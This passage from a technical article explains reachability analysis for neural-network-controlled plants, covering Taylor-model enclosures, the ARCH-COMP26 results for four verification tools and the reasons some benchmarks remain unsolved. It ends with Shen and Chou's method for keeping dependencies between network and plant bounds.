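To get a proof, the analysis has to enclose the trajectory during the whole step. For the same start, assume that the state stays in the box [0.8, 1] × [−0.6, 0]. There the acceleration lies between −2 and −0.952. Over 0.3 seconds, this keeps the velocity between −0.6 and 0 and the position between 0.82 and 1, inside the assumed box. The argument looks circular, but a fixed-point theorem makes it valid. If the calculation maps the box into itself, the true trajectory can't leave the box during the step. Integrating the acceleration twice then gives

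0.910 ≤ x₁(0.3) ≤ 0.957,

which contains the true value. Discretisation has become an enlargement like the other two losses, and smaller steps now make the bound tighter.

The box also covers the states between steps. For linear plants, the method in *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (2018) covers them by enlarging the initial set before the first step. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) saves computation by starting with a large step and trying a smaller one only when the set's safety can't be proved with the larger one.

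For nonlinear plants, many tools replace the box with a Taylor model, a polynomial in the starting state and time plus an interval that bounds the error. The polynomial preserves the links between states that a box would lose. In their version, Shen and Chou guess an error interval, integrate the dynamics once and check whether the new interval lies inside the guess. If it does, they shrink the interval. Otherwise, they enlarge the guess and try again.

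### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results for plants with neural network controllers. The networks have at most five hidden layers and fewer than a thousand neurons. In most benchmarks the plant runs in continuous time, while the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output constant in between.

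Four tools took part on 12 benchmarks:

- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for the network. These extend the zonotopes described earlier by allowing products and powers of the entries of ξ, so the sets can be curved.
- CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's affine bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant, and splits the initial set.
- JuliaReach encloses the network's output in zonotopes and also uses Taylor models for the plant.
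- immrax uses CROWN with either intervals or polytopes.

The table gives running times in seconds for some of the instances the tools verified. A dash means the tool's results don't list the instance.

| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cart with rotating arm, ReLU network | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 | – |
| Cart with rotating arm, sigmoid network | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
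| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown | 67 | 825 | – |
| Quadrotor with 12 states | 33 | 3,466 | unknown | – |
| Navigation, standard training | 412 | 135 | not verified | – |
| Navigation, set-based training | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | unknown | – |
| Pole on a cart | 227, smaller initial set | unknown | – | – |

Some benchmarks violate their specifications. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all found counterexamples for a simple airplane model and for the double pendulum's second controller, which has a stricter specification. CORA and JuliaReach confirmed their counterexamples by computing reachable sets around the violating run, because an ordinary simulation has rounding and integration errors.

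In the vertical collision-avoidance benchmark, the pilot may choose among several accelerations after most advisories, and the specification covers every choice. The tools fixed one rule for choosing, such as always taking the middle acceleration, so their successful results don't prove the full specification.

### Where the tools failed

The docking benchmark has a linear plant with four states, so plant nonlinearity can't explain why it remains unsolved. Sasaki and colleagues blame the specification, which limits the spacecraft's speed by a nonlinear function of its distance from the target. But JuliaReach verified the same specification with half the range of initial velocities. In the original initial set, the largest starting speed at the corner nearest the target is 0.396 metres per second, just under the limit of 0.403. With half the velocities, the starting speed is at most 0.198.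 CORA's reachable set also grew rapidly over the 40 seconds, although simulated trajectories looked stable.

The pole on a cart is hard for a different reason. Its controller updates every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in 10 seconds, compared with 50 for the unicycle, and the verifier must relax the network again at each update. The position and angle must also end within 0.001 of zero. CORA succeeded only after shrinking the initial set to 40 per cent of its width in each dimension, which left 2.6 per cent of its volume.

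JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only from an initial set 100 times narrower than the full set in each of six coordinates. CROWN-Reach covered the full set by splitting it into 1,024 cells, which took almost an hour.

The two instances of the navigation benchmark have the same plant, initial set and specification, so they isolate the effect of the network. One controller was trained on whole sets of states, and the other was trained on single points, as is standard. CORA verified the set-trained controller about 180 times faster than the standard one, which required recursive splitting. CROWN-Reach needed 25 cells for the set-trained controller and 640 for the standard one. Training can therefore affect the running time more than the choice of tool does.

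### What the competition can and can't show

All tools ran on the same server, but the comparison is not controlled, because each tool's developers chose its settings and how to split the initial set, and the tools use different programming languages. JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes in 2025 to 14 minutes, mainly because its developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries. The organisers say they don't aim to rank the tools.

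immrax also analysed a different loop, in which the network updates the control continuously. It reported a violation for the single pendulum, which the other three tools verified with sampled control. Both results can be correct. For the attitude-control benchmark, its results table reports a violation while the text says that it verified the specification, so that result is unclear.

None of the four tools is described as using semidefinite programs with quadratic constraints, so the competition didn't test how well such programs work on these benchmarks. The benchmarks don't suit Reach-SDP, because most of the plants are nonlinear and run in continuous time. The competition also offers discrete-time versions, but it produces them with Euler's method, so a proof for one of them wouldn't cover the original continuous-time plant.

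Docking would be the fairest test because its linear plant has an exact discrete-time form. Its network has 512 neurons, which gives 130,816 pairwise constraints. By the earlier estimate for interior-point solvers, the linear system for one program would take up nearly 140 gigabytes. The server had enough memory for that, but each step would need several such programs. Leaving out the pairwise constraints would make the programs much smaller but would probably loosen their bounds. Two of the four tools use CROWN's affine bounds, on which Reach-LP also relies.

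### Keeping the links between network and plant

A tool that alternates between bounding the network and bounding the plant can lose precision when it passes results from one step to the next. Shen and Chou note that earlier combinations of Taylor models and CROWN typically converted the set of states to intervals before bounding the network, a conversion that discards the dependencies between state variables.

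Their method avoids this by forcing CROWN's upper and lower functions to have the same slope. For a ReLU on [−1, 1], the two functions could be x/2 and x/2 + ½. Together they describe a linear function plus an interval, which is a Taylor model, so the plant calculation can use it directly. The method keeps only the linear terms and a limited set of quadratic ones so that it runs efficiently on a graphics processor.

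Shen and Chou compared it with two alternatives over ten steps, using 128 random initial sets. On a discrete-time neural network model, bounding all steps jointly with CROWN gave slightly tighter sets but took about 100 times as long. On a continuous-time quadrotor, immrax was slightly faster but its sets were much looser, and up to 95 per cent of them had infinite volume because of numerical overflow. That test used immrax's interval method, whereas most of immrax's competition results used polytopes.

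Splitting each initial set into eight cells reduced the volume of Shen and Chou's own sets from 91.9 to 27.6 and raised the running time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. Because the calculation is differentiable, they could also tighten the bounds with gradient steps. Twenty steps reduced the volume to 18.2 but took 108 milliseconds.

Long horizons remain difficult. For a quadrotor with a neural controller, the median volume of the computed sets was 1.9 times that of a box around sampled states at the original horizon and 18.6 times at a horizon five times as long. These medians exclude sets with infinite volume, which made up 42 per cent of cases. Splitting the roll, pitch and yaw angles reduced the ratio at the longest horizon to 6.2 and the share of infinite sets to 24 per cent.

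The method can also analyse plants that are themselves neural networks trained on recorded motion. Shen and Chou penalised large reachable sets during this training, which made the sets much tighter and the models' predictions only slightly worse. But the guarantee covers the learned model, not the robot. Shen and Chou suggest enlarging the sets by a calibrated bound on the model's error, for example from conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to set an error margin that holds with a chosen probability. The guarantee would then be statistical, since the robot could still leave the computed set when the model's error exceeds the margin.
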